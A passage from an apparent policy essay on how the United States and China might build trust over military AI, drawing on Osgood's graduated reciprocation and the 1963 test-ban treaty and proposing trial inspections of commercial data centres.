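Americans would also want evidence about the connection between Chinese companies and the PLA, because Kot found that this connection made them most suspicious. Beijing could publish how much computing power its armed forces use, let outsiders examine how a company such as DeepSeek separates civilian from military work, or bar some laboratories from taking military contracts. A government that wanted to use its whole AI industry to overtake the American armed forces would be reluctant to do any of these things. Washington could not easily promise a similar ban on military contracts, because the Pentagon has contracts with OpenAI and Google.

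China could also reassure Americans by letting a company openly release a model ahead of every American one. But Americans might complain that China had given everyone a dangerous hacking tool.

Neither government will want to make a large concession first. The psychologist Charles Osgood suggested in 1962 that a state begin with small steps, announce them in advance, invite the other side to match them and continue only if the other side does so. President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Each could detect the others' explosions from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

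Data centre construction is the part of AI that is easiest to see from a distance, but stopping it would harm ordinary businesses and reveal nothing about how existing sites are used. A better first exchange might be for each country to let the other's experts test inspection methods at one of its large commercial data centres. Each side would choose a harmless site, so the trial would prove almost nothing about dominance, but the experts would learn whether they could tell a data centre that serves customers from one that runs automated researchers.
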